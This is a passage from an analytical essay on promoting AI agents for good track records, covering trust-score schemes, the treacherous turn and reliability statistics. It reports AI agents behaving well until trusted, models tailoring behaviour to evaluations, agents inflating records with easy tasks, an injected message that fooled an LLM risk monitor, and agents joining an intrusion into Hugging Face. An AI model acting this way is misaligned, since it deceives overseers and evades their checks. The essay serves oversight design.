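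The difficulty of the tasks doesn't matter either, unless the company changes the importance weights of the signals. The default weight is 1, so filing 21 emails counts as much as paying 21 invoices.

Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* limits gains to 50 points a day and requires seven days of observation before an agent moves up a tier. It also gives a different formula, in which policy compliance counts for 35%, task success and the absence of unusual behaviour for 25% each, and valid credentials for 15%. Under this formula, a failed task takes at least 25 points off the total and a policy violation about 18. These penalties seem the wrong way round for a manufacturer, since a failed task may be a timeout, while a policy violation may be an attempt to pay an unapproved supplier.

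An agent can also gain privileges without a record of its own. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, an overview of the part of the toolkit that enforces the rings, describes how a high-scoring agent can vouch for a low-scoring one and get it into Ring 2. The sponsor stakes some of its reputation, and both agents lose reputation if the sponsored agent misbehaves.

### Where a new agent starts

According to mosiddi's post, new agents start in Ring 3 and earn higher privileges. Much of the toolkit's documentation contradicts this. The identity specification requires every new agent to start with a score of 500, which is in Ring 2 by the post's thresholds. Microsoft's tutorial *Trust and Identity* also starts agents at 500 and raises the minimum score for Ring 2 to exactly 500, so they still begin in Ring 2.

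The calibration guide sets an agent's starting score by its origin. An agent registered with a verified human sponsor gets 600, and one registered without a sponsor gets 450. An unregistered agent that the company discovers on its systems gets 200, the only starting score low enough for Ring 3.

*Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (Microsoft, 2026), a draft with the same date as the identity specification, comes closest to supporting the post. It requires a score above 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Ring 2.

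| Microsoft document | Starting score | Minimum for Ring 2 | Ring of a new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| April blog post | none given | 400 | Ring 3 |
| Identity specification | 500 | none given | Ring 2 by the post's threshold |
| Identity tutorial | 500 | 500 | Ring 2 |
| Calibration guide, verified sponsor | 600 | none given | Ring 2 by the post's threshold |
| Hypervisor specification | none given | above 0.60 | Ring 3 |

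If 500 out of 1000 becomes 0.5 on the hypervisor's scale, the new agent starts in Ring 3. The conversion may be more complicated, because the hypervisor adjusts the raw score for environmental factors. Even with a simple conversion, an agent that starts at 600 is at the edge of Ring 2, and a single good signal could move it into that ring.

These differences affect what an agent can do before it has any track record. The calibration guide suggests three sets of thresholds for particular actions. Under the strictest set, recommended for regulated industries, an agent needs a score of 600 to write data, and a new agent with a verified sponsor starts with 600. Under the middle set, the same agent could also send email on its first day. Those privileges would come from its registration and its sponsor, which are evidence of identity.

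Other agents may be less willing to trust a new agent. *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (Microsoft, 2025) sets the default threshold for trust between agents at 700, and in its worked example, a handshake fails because the new agent has a score of only 500.

Whether the purchasing agent can pay an invoice depends on which document's rules apply. The hypervisor specification sets the ring required for each type of action: Ring 3 for reading, Ring 2 for reversible changes, Ring 1 for irreversible changes, and Ring 0 for administration. Paying an invoice is nearly irreversible, so it requires Ring 1. The agent could reach Ring 1 under the blog post's thresholds with 700 points, which takes 21 easy tasks, but the specification requires a score above 0.95 and a consensus in the agent's favour.

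The post and the specification also differ about the top ring, Ring 0. By the post's thresholds, any agent with 900 points could change policies, presumably including the ones that restrict it. The specification never grants Ring 0 based on a score and requires a human engineer to approve such actions. This is much safer, because it keeps agents from rewriting the company's rules for scoring them. Since the specifications are drafts and the thresholds are adjustable, a company that adopts the toolkit should set the starting ring itself and check that new agents start there.

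The specification also describes temporary promotion, which would suit payments better than a permanent place in Ring 1. An agent with a score of at least 0.85 and a sponsor's backing could request Ring 1 access for five minutes by default, and an hour at most. The public preview of the software rejects all of these requests.

### Public reputation and private thresholds

A single score forces every part of a company to agree on what 700 points are worth. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February paper from Google DeepMind, avoid this by separating reputation from trust. Reputation is an agent's public, verifiable history. Trust is a private threshold that each delegator sets for the task at hand. If R(a, k) is the reputation of agent a for tasks of kind k, and θ(t) is the delegator's threshold for task t, the agent qualifies only if

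R(a, k) ≥ θ(t)

This rule has the same form as Google's rule for laptops, but it depends on an agent's past conduct instead of a device's present state. A price-comparison agent with thousands of accurate quotes might qualify to look up the cost of steel but not to change a supplier's bank details.

An agent's authority grows in steps as its reputation improves. An agent with little trust is subject to mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, while one with a strong reputation works with minimal intervention. Monitoring trusted agents less closely saves the delegator money. Tomašev and colleagues also expect reputation to act as an incentive in a market for agents, because an agent with a damaged reputation would get less work in future.

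An agent can inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A purchasing agent that could choose its own work might pay ten thousand stationery invoices and leave every disputed bill to a human. A cautious company that gives its new agent only the easy invoices will produce the same misleading record by accident, and may then promote the agent to work that the record doesn't cover.

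As one remedy, Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials. Each would certify that the agent had completed a particular task to a given specification, or that it had a particular skill. The manufacturer could then ask for evidence that the agent had handled bank changes correctly, and disregard its record with stationery. This works only if the signers are honest, which raises the separate problem of rating fraud.

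Another approach is to judge the result and also score how clearly the agent reasoned and whether it followed safety rules. This could expose an agent that pays the right invoice for a bad reason. But the paper acknowledges that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what is going on inside it, so a clear explanation is limited evidence of a sound decision.

An agent's record can also be wrong about who was at fault. An agent that faithfully carries out a malicious person's instructions may lose reputation for it, so auditors have to distinguish the agent's failures from its user's. Errors can also be discovered late. A supplier whose payment went to a fraudster may not complain for weeks, and the agent may have been promoted by then. Tomašev and colleagues would correct the reputation retroactively, but this doesn't recover anything the agent lost in the meantime.

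Tomašev and colleagues would give reputation less influence over dangerous actions. An agent with a good enough reputation could hold standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, permission would last only as long as the task, with human approval where appropriate. One reason they give is that even an agent with an excellent record can become a confused deputy. Under this design, the manufacturer's purchasing agent could earn the right to file emails and draft orders freely, but each large payment would still need its own permission. The paper doesn't test its proposed design, but this division is sensible because it relies on the record mostly where mistakes do little harm.

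### Trial runs on Wikipedia

The English-language Wikipedia has long used a simpler system for its bots, which are programs that edit pages automatically. Before a bot can edit articles, its operator files a public request that describes the task, how often the bot will run and how many pages it will change. Any editor can comment. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of volunteers, can then authorise a trial, often 50 edits or a few days' work. After people inspect the edits, the group approves the task, asks for another trial or turns it down.

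A Wikipedia bot gets permission for the task it was tested on, and its operator usually has to file a new request for a substantially different task. A bot that has repaired links for ten years hasn't earned the right to delete pages. Only an administrator may operate a bot with an administrator's powers. Wikipedia thus combines a track record with delegation, since the record qualifies the bot for one job and the operator's status limits which jobs are possible.

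The Wikipedia trial avoids the problem of easy tasks because it consists of the same work that the bot will do afterwards. The manufacturer could copy it by having people check 50 payments to existing suppliers, and then approving the agent for that kind of payment only. But a Wikipedia trial is low-risk because the site keeps every old version of a page and any editor can reverse a bad edit. Payments are harder to reverse, so the manufacturer would have to check the trial payments before they went out.

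### How users extend trust to Claude

Many users give AI agents more freedom without any formal gates. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default for approval before actions such as editing files or running commands, but users can turn on automatic approval. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, newer users ran about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

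Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. In the Cloud Security Alliance's terms, experienced users are moving their agent from Junior towards Senior.

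The data show that people trust an agent more as they gain experience with it, which is some support for designing systems around that pattern. The data are weaker evidence that the trust is justified. Users may approve more because the agent has proved reliable, because they have become better at giving it instructions, or because they are tired of approval prompts. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, so even if they are willing to let an agent change code, it doesn't follow that they should let one pay invoices.

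Anthropic intends to follow a similar course with Claude as a whole. The constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants Claude to think and behave, says the company aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. This differs from promoting a single purchasing agent because the trust concerns the model's values and judgement across all its uses. Anthropic also ties the change to better tools for sharing context, verifying claims and communicating with the model, not just to good behaviour. It considers giving AI systems irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step, and wants to avoid taking it now wherever possible.

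## The case against ever promoting an agent for past behaviour

Suppose the purchasing agent has made 6,000 supervised payments in three months. Every payment was below $5,000 and went to an existing supplier, and the finance manager found nothing wrong with any of them. The company now wants to let the agent pay up to $50,000 without asking her. Opponents of earned trust say the 6,000 payments don't justify this, for the following reasons:

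1. The agent made its record with particular inputs, at particular stakes and with particular software.
2. Promotion changes the stakes.
3. An agent that is misled, altered or strategic can have the same record as a sound one.
4. The record therefore can't justify the promotion.

The company can check the first premise in its own logs. Perhaps none of the 6,000 emails contained a hidden instruction. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) raises a similar problem with trust scores that pass from one company's agent to another's. The score arrives without the evidence behind it, and the receiving agent may work under quite different norms, so a bare score is "worse than passing nothing" if the receiver naively trusts it. A record can also go out of date. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent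 that a firm approved on certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption can break those assumptions without any change to the agent's model, strategy or credentials.

The second premise is true almost by definition, since promotion means letting the agent do more, or do the same work with less checking. If the finance manager merely stops reviewing payments in advance, a mistake she would have caught now costs money. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that a task can become more dangerous just by entering a new phase, as when an agent goes from drafting messages to sending them.

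The third premise is hard to deny as a claim about what is possible. An agent that would obey a hidden instruction has a clean record until somebody sends it one. If a vendor replaced the agent's model last night, the record describes the old model. An agent with aims of its own might pay honestly for as long as someone is checking. The conclusion depends on how common such agents are, which is an empirical question. If they are rare enough, a record could justify a promotion even though it can't rule them out.

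### Who distrusts the record

Security engineers can accept the third premise without supposing that an agent wants anything, because they worry about outsiders. Silverlock says of safety instructions in a prompt that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Attackers can also manipulate a model's judgement about risk. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a research system in which a language model scored each tool call for risk and halted any that scored 3 out of 10 or more until a person decided. When the researchers inserted a fake user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score was below 3.

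Edward Liebig, in *Trust Doesn’t Automatically Transfer Authority*, imagines an agent sending a pump's waveform to a specialist agent that everyone trusts to analyse it. He asks whether the specialist may also read the pump's full maintenance history or create a maintenance request. "I don't think those are really trust questions anymore," he writes. "They're authority questions." *Artificial Id* (2026) applies the same distinction between trust and authority to agents that learn. It argues that authorisation "cannot depend solely on behavior observed during training", because behaviour and circumstances can change afterwards.

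Zhang and Zhang also object that the evidence for promotion, such as test results and error rates, often comes from the same session that would gain more authority, which gives "the beneficiary partial control over its own privilege."

Writers on AI risk worry about the agent's own aims. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a plan to keep a superintelligent AI in a closed environment and release it once it had behaved well. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes him calling good behaviour there "a convergent instrumental goal for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike". Either kind would behave well in order to be released. The unfriendly kind would change its behaviour only when people could no longer stop it, a change Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

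In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them. The alignment then has to hold in conditions the developers could never test thoroughly. Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. It isn't safe to give an AI a catastrophic option to see whether it would refuse.

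These writers are discussing AIs that could overpower humanity. A manufacturer that wrongly promotes its purchasing agent loses money, but it can then demote the agent. The argument therefore applies to the manufacturer mainly where one payment could do serious, permanent damage.

A strategic agent would also need a reason to wait until it is trusted before misbehaving. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they cite experiments in which models tailored their behaviour to evaluations. Some safety researchers have also become less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, and that David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer still considers some of the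 biggest problems far from solved.

A company can doubt its agent without expecting it to betray the company deliberately. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, lists dishonesty and vulnerability to attack among the unsolved problems and says that AI is "still far from the standards of reliability and security" that high-stakes uses require.

### Three strengths of the view

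The strictest version allows no promotion for past behaviour. The purchasing agent would have the same limit after 6,000 payments as on its first day, though the company could still raise it for other reasons, such as having started to buy more expensive parts. Google's rules for laptops likewise gave a device no credit for years without an incident.

A more moderate version lets a record lower an agent's privilege but never raise it. Zabolotnii's rule is that low confidence may reduce autonomy, while "high confidence does not waive independent checks." If g₁ to gₙ are the mandatory checks on an action, each worth 1 if it passes, the agent may act only if

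g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 1 and … and gₙ = 1

For a $50,000 payment, the checks might be that the account number matches the supplier register, that a purchase order exists and that the finance manager has approved the payment. A check counts as failed if its result is unknown. An agent's poor record could lead to a further review, but the finance manager would still have to approve the payment however good the record was.

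Zabolotnii compared this rule with a weighted risk score on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to write to a file. With the example weights, the score allowed 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked and all 24 that needed review. After tuning in hindsight, the score matched the mandatory checks on every case. But Zabolotnii proved that, under a few conditions, the two rules always agree only if any single warning is enough to stop the action, regardless of good marks elsewhere.

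On a further 124 cases written by another vendor's model, the checks missed 35 of 79 planted faults. The tuned score did no better, because neither rule can respond to a fault that no check detects. The experiment is good evidence against trading one safety condition for another, but it provides little evidence about how well a long record predicts conduct, because it compared ways of combining warnings about a single action.

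The weakest version of the case against promotion lets an agent earn more privileges through past behaviour, but only for reversible actions, which is close to what Tomašev and colleagues propose. They class drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible, and sending an external email, deleting a database or making a trade as irreversible.

It can be hard to tell which actions are reversible. Restoring a supplier's old account number in the register doesn't bring back a payment that went to the new account in the meantime. To judge whether an action is reversible, the company therefore has to consider what other people and programs will do with the agent's work before a mistake in it is corrected.

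Zhang and Zhang propose a related compromise, in which the user sets a ceiling that the agent's performance can never change. If B is the set of effects under the ceiling and P′ is the authority that the system proposes to give the agent, the agent gets

P = P′ ∩ B

Good work can earn the agent more of the permissions in B, but only a new grant from the user can replace B. This is the weakest version of the view that agents should never be promoted for past behaviour if B contains only reversible actions, but if B includes $50,000 payments, a good record can still lead to an expensive promotion. Zhang and Zhang accept that when an agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, the only guarantee is that an attacker can't exceed B. The manufacturer should therefore set B at what it could afford to lose, even if it starts the agent much lower. To justify a tighter guarantee, it would need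 evidence that the agent can't produce, such as an independent evaluation or a new human signature.

Shajari also allows new evidence to expand an agent's authority, up to a fixed ceiling, but rejects the idea that authority should simply grow as an agent matures. So a complete ban on promotion for past behaviour is unusual even among critics of earned trust.

### Why agents differ from employees

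The Cloud Security Alliance named its levels after job titles, and companies promote buyers who have done well. Shajari argues that companies can trust employees partly because of the controls around them. Some of these controls work for software too. For example, a rule that two people must share a sensitive task can become a requirement for independent approval. But an agent has no career or reputation to protect. A buyer who steals $50,000 risks losing her job and being convicted of a crime, and the company can't threaten an agent with anything comparable.

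Supporters of earned trust can reply that the agent's vendor could be penalised instead. That would give the vendor a reason to design the agent more carefully, but it wouldn't deter an agent already working for a fraudster.

Companies can also copy agents. If the manufacturer promotes a bad human buyer, only that buyer gets a higher limit, but if it promotes a flawed agent and runs ten copies, all ten have the flaw. Bad behaviour can also spread between agents. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation that summer in which about 1,200 agents set up a shared message board. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although investigators also found cases of refusal and restraint. Copying has an advantage too, because ten copies doing the same work build up a record ten times as fast.

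People also change slowly, while a vendor can quickly replace the model an agent runs on. Zhang and Zhang warn that an agent may also change itself by saving text from an untrusted source as a rule for later use. After either change, the company's record is of what is effectively a different agent.

Some differences between agents and people favour agents. Carlsmith expects that AIs will soon undergo far more extensive behavioural testing than even highly trusted people do. A company can run an agent through thousands of versions of the same temptation, changing one detail each time, which it could never do with a candidate for finance manager. It can also be reasonable to trust someone in a situation they have never faced. Carlsmith says he is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him, even though Bob has never had the chance. But that confidence draws on long experience of Bob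 and of people in general, and nobody has that much experience with a new model.

The comparison with employees is even weaker if the agent is more capable than its judges. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child has to choose an adult to run a company. A dishonest candidate may understand the child's tests better than the child does. This is less of a worry for an agent that matches invoices, since the finance manager can check its work.

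Companies keep checks even on employees with good records. A treasurer with twenty years of honest service may still need a second signature on a large transfer. So the comparison with employees supports promoting agents to some extent, but also keeping independent checks on the largest payments.

### Tests are past behaviour too

A company that refuses to consider past behaviour has trouble explaining why it gave an agent its first permissions. Someone presumably tested the purchasing agent before it paid its first invoice, and the results of those tests are a record of its past behaviour.

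John Danaher makes a similar argument against Bostrom in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. He argues that if safe behaviour in tests never counts as evidence of safety, Bostrom has revived David Hume's doubt that past sunrises show the sun will rise tomorrow. People rightly ignore that doubt in everyday life. Danaher also considers the opposite response of taking the treacherous turn seriously and shutting down all AI research.

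The objection works against anyone who says that past behaviour is never evidence, but it is weaker against the numbered argument, which gives a specific reason to expect a change. A strategic agent might gain from being honest until its limit goes up, while the sun has no such incentive to rise. A defender of the strict view can also base the first permission on the size of the possible loss, as the designers of capability tokens do.

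Deliberate tests have an advantage over ordinary work because the tester chooses the inputs. The manufacturer can send its agent a hundred hostile emails with no real money at stake, while three months of normal business might not include one. But some tests are worse evidence than a work record like the 6,000 payments, which came from the agent doing its job. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise the common practice of describing a situation to a model in a few lines and asking what it would do. They argue that the answers are unlikely to represent the behaviour of a working agent, which receives a long stream of messages and files and can act through tools, though they call their evidence preliminary.

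Other critics think the case for distrust lacks evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say this about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* adds that the book discusses accidents with reactors and spacecraft but never the reactors and spacecraft that worked, and that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single fatal threshold. If so, a company could raise an agent's limit in small steps and learn from each. Carlsmith accepts that one successful step into danger can be meaningful evidence about the next, but each step is still a new risk. Small steps would reveal an agent that makes more mistakes with larger invoices, but not one that is waiting for a payment large enough to be worth stealing.

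### The cost of refusing every promotion

Refusing every promotion can bring back the burden of approving everything by hand. Zhang and Zhang add that fixed, narrow permissions may eventually stop a useful agent from finishing its work.

Refusing to promote an agent for its past behaviour creates less review work for routine invoices, where a capability token can take its limits from the purchase order and people need to review only the payments with no matching order. It creates more for open-ended work, which may have no such document. The amount of review work doesn't make the agent's record better evidence for promotion, and the company may reasonably decide to accept that work for a few dangerous actions.

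### Competence and intent

The best reply is that a record can show what an agent can do, even if it shows little about what the agent is trying to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish a model's capabilities, which are the things it would usually succeed at if it tried, from its propensities, which are the things it tends to do. An agent might pretend to be worse at matching invoices than it is, but it can't match 6,000 of them correctly without being able to do the job. Honest payments are weaker evidence of honest intent, because a strategic agent would make them too.

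An agent's record is also weak evidence of how well it resists attacks unless it has faced them. An agent may be competent and have no bad intentions, yet still be easy to fool.

The earlier bound on expected loss, p × L, shows why this matters. Let e be the chance that the agent makes an honest mistake on a payment, h the chance that an outsider has hijacked it, and s the chance that it is pursuing aims of its own. If L is the most the company can lose on the payment, the expected loss is at most

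(e + h + s) × L

A clean record mainly lowers the company's estimate of e, while promotion raises L, which multiplies e, h and s. Suppose, with invented figures, that e is 2% for a new agent, h and s together are 0.05%, and the limit is $5,000. The expected loss is then at most $102.50 per payment. If three months of good work reduce the estimate of e to 0.1% and the company raises the limit to $50,000, the maximum expected loss falls to $75. A company willing to accept the first risk should accept the second, even though it still can't rule out a hijacked or strategic agent.

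But a higher limit also makes the agent a more attractive target. If h and s together rise to 0.5% after the promotion, the bound becomes $300, and the promotion isn't safe despite the good record. The competence reply therefore shows that a record can sometimes justify a promotion, but it works best when L stays the same. The 6,000 payments are a good reason for the finance manager to stop checking every small invoice for arithmetic errors, but a much weaker reason to let the agent send $50,000 without her.

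## How much a clean record can prove

The example of 6,000 supervised payments assumed that good work had cut the chance of an honest mistake from 2% to 0.1%. A company can check a figure like this with a short calculation if it assumes that the agent, its tasks and the sums at stake stay the same. The answer depends heavily on how rare a failure the company is worried about.

### The rule of three

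Suppose the purchasing agent has an unknown chance p of failing on any one action, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. Its chance of completing n actions without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean record would take surprising luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so the highest plausible value of p is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

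p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which the Canadian statistician Hanley set out in 1983. Eypasch explained it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some of them were reporting keyhole operations without any deaths. In the published series that Eypasch examined, no patient had lost a limb or died because of a damaged major blood vessel. But the series were so small that the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one and 12 in 100 in another.

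If the purchasing agent takes 50 actions every day for eight weeks and never fails, it has 2,800 clean actions. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3/2,800, or about one failure in 930 actions. At 18,250 actions a year, the agent could still fail about 20 times. If each failure were a wrong payment at the $5,000 limit, the company would lose about $100,000.

The bound is a worst case, and the agent may never fail. But a record this short depends heavily on luck. An agent that fails on average once in 2,800 actions has a 37% chance of getting through eight weeks without a failure.

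The Cloud Security Alliance also requires eight weeks without a critical incident before an agent can reach its top level. The Alliance's accuracy thresholds are much easier to test. An agent needs only 60 clean actions to show that its accuracy is above 95%, and 300 to show that it is above 99%. At 50 actions a day, 300 actions take six days. Eight weeks is therefore plenty of time to measure everyday accuracy, but far too short to rule out a critical incident every few weeks.

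A busier agent doesn't solve this problem. If an agent has run without failure for a period t₀, the bound on its expected number of failures over a later period t is

3t/t₀

Eight clean weeks are consistent with up to about 20 failures a year, whether the agent takes 50 actions a day or 5,000. The busier agent's record sets a lower limit on its failure rate per action, but the agent also takes proportionally more actions, so the yearly limit is the same. To lower that limit to one failure a year, the company would need three clean years.

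### The chance of another clean run

A manager who is about to stop checking payments may be more interested in whether the next few weeks will go well. Bayesian statistics can answer this, but it needs a prior, which is a statement of what the manager believed before seeing the record. A uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that the next m actions are clean, after n clean ones, is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ over all values of p, divided by the average of (1 − p)ⁿ. These averages are 1/(n + m + 1) and 1/(n + 1), so the chance is

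(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

For the purchasing agent, with n = 2,800, this gives:

| Period ahead | Further actions | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| next action | 1 | 99.96% |
| next day | 50 | 98% |
| next eight weeks | 2,800 | 50% |
| next year | 18,250 | 13% |

A clean run of any length has about an even chance of being repeated in full.

These figures depend on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1, which raises the chance of a second clean eight weeks from 50% to about 71%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when there have been no failures, and recommends using what the decision-maker already knows. The manufacturer might, for example, start from the error rates of similar agents at other companies.

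*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that cautious bounds can distort later calculations, and that the pessimism compounds when several are combined. Suppose the manufacturer is choosing between an old agent known to fail 1% of the time and a new one with 100 clean actions. By the rule of three, the new agent could fail up to 3% of the time, which makes it look three times worse. But under the uniform prior its expected failure rate is 1/(n + 2), or just under 1%, so the two are about equal. The manufacturer should therefore use the expected rate to calculate expected losses, and the rule of three to estimate how bad things could plausibly be. For the purchasing agent after eight weeks, the expected rate is about 6.5 failures a year, compared with the bound of 20.

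### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied this reasoning to software that people's lives depend on. Regulators wanted critical systems on civil aircraft to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. With a prior that represents ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini calculated that software that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a chance of

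t₀/(t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without one. An even chance of a billion clean hours therefore takes a billion clean hours of testing, which is more than 100,000 years.

A strong prior belief that a program is reliable can shorten the test, but only by assuming most of the conclusion. In one example, an engineer tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million. With a typical prior that allows this conclusion, the engineer must have believed before the test that the program had a 46% chance of lasting that long.

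Some faults are also so rare that ordinary use is unlikely to reveal them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running. One such fault hardly matters, but a system may have thousands of them.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that better statistics can't solve the problem, because there is too little evidence to analyse. One alternative is to design the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. They mention British nuclear industry guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. Plants therefore need separate safety mechanisms. A payment limit similarly reduces how reliable the purchasing agent needs to be. The agent would need 30,000 clean actions, or 600 days, to demonstrate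 a failure rate even as low as one in 10,000.

### How a score can hide a disaster

Real records usually contain some failures, and many systems reduce them to one number. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for online traders that is based on the same uniform prior. If r is the number of good outcomes and s the number of bad ones, the score is

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

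A newcomer scores 0.5, and a trader with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 0.8. For short records, this score is better than the share of good outcomes, because a trader with one good outcome and no bad ones gets 0.67 instead of 1.

However, the formula counts every bad outcome equally. Suppose an agent makes 998 correct payments of $50 each, then sends $50,000 to a fraudster. Its score is 999/1,001, or 0.998, although it has lost slightly more than its correct payments combined. The score would be the same if its one failure had been a mistyped invoice number.

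Jøsang and Ismail allow each outcome to be weighted by the value of the transaction, so that trivial sales don't sway a rating too much. If every $50 counts as one unit, the fraudulent payment counts as 1,000 bad outcomes, and the score falls to 0.50. This is much more sensible than 0.998, but an agent that has just lost $50,000 now has the same score as a new agent with no history. Transaction value can also be a poor measure of harm, since an agent can email every supplier's bank details to a stranger without making a payment.

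A company can avoid these problems by keeping a separate count for each severity of failure. If pᵢ is the chance of a failure of severity i, and Lᵢ is what such a failure costs, the expected loss per action is

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₖLₖ

Suppose the purchasing agent has made 30 typing errors and no fraudulent payments in 2,800 actions. The company knows the agent's rate of typing errors fairly well, at about 1%. It knows only that the rate of fraudulent payments is probably below one in 930, and the agent's accurate typing is little evidence that the rate is any lower.

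Discounting old outcomes also limits how much evidence a score can hold. Jøsang and Ismail include an optional forgetting factor λ, which shrinks the weight of all earlier feedback each time new feedback arrives, so the total weight can never exceed 1/(1 − λ). With λ at 0.99, a million good outcomes count as only 100. The moving average in Microsoft's toolkit gives the newest signal a weight of 0.1, so its effective memory is about ten signals. One completely bad signal lowers a component's score from 1 to 0.9, and 22 good signals bring it back above 0.99. Forgetting makes sense for agents that change, but a score with such a short memory can't provide evidence about failures that happen once in a thousand actions.

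### When 2,800 actions count for less

The rule of three requires independent trials, and invoices often aren't independent. Suppose the agent's 2,800 actions consist of 70 invoices from each of 40 suppliers, and each supplier always uses the same template. If the agent can read a template once, it can probably read it 70 times. Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of repetition with an effective sample size. For groups of k similar items with a correlation of ρ within each group, it is

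n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 2,800 invoices provide as much evidence as about 79 independent ones, and the bound rises from one failure in 930 to roughly one in 26. If the agent always succeeds or always fails with a given template, they provide only as much evidence as 40 independent invoices.

The same problem affects copies of an agent, which share its flaws, and agents that check each other. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even different programs written by separate teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. So if two agents each miss one forged invoice in 100, the manufacturer can't assume that both will miss the same invoice only once in 10,000.

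Easy tasks can also distort the record. Suppose 56 of the 2,800 actions were changes to a supplier's bank details, about one a day, and the rest were routine. The overall bound of 20 failures a year still holds if the mix of work stays the same. But the agent has made only 56 bank changes without a failure, so it could be getting one in 19 of them wrong. All 20 failures could then be bank changes, which are probably the most expensive mistakes it can make. For the same reason, Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use. They also note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, so a vendor's figures from other customers may not apply to the manufacturer.

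Finally, a record is clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If reviewers detect a fraction d of failures, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3/(dn)

If the finance manager notices only a third of the agent's mistakes, its 2,800 apparently clean actions are consistent with up to about 59 failures a year instead of 20. If a reviewer approves everything, d (the share of mistakes the reviewer catches) is zero, and the record is no evidence that the agent is reliable. The company can estimate d by adding some deliberately wrong payments to the review queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

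Late discovery has a similar effect. If suppliers take up to four weeks to complain about a missing payment, the company can't yet count the last four of the eight weeks as clean. The remaining 1,400 actions are consistent with about 39 failures a year.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's driverless taxis have one of the best-documented track records of any autonomous system. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's published safety data. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. They were in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the estimated 58 or so that human drivers would have had.

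This record is informative partly because the cars were in roughly 180 injury crashes, enough to measure the rate directly instead of only setting an upper bound. Their crashes are also unlikely to go uncounted, because a federal order requires operators to report them. Human drivers fail to report about half of all their crashes and a third of those with injuries, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. The cars' rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles can also be compared with the rate for human drivers, so nobody has to decide in the abstract whether it is acceptable.

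Researchers at the institute checked the comparison independently, although they had to rely on Waymo for its mileage. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 977 incidents involving several companies' self-driving cars between 2021 and 2024. They kept only real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, then judged which of these a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%).

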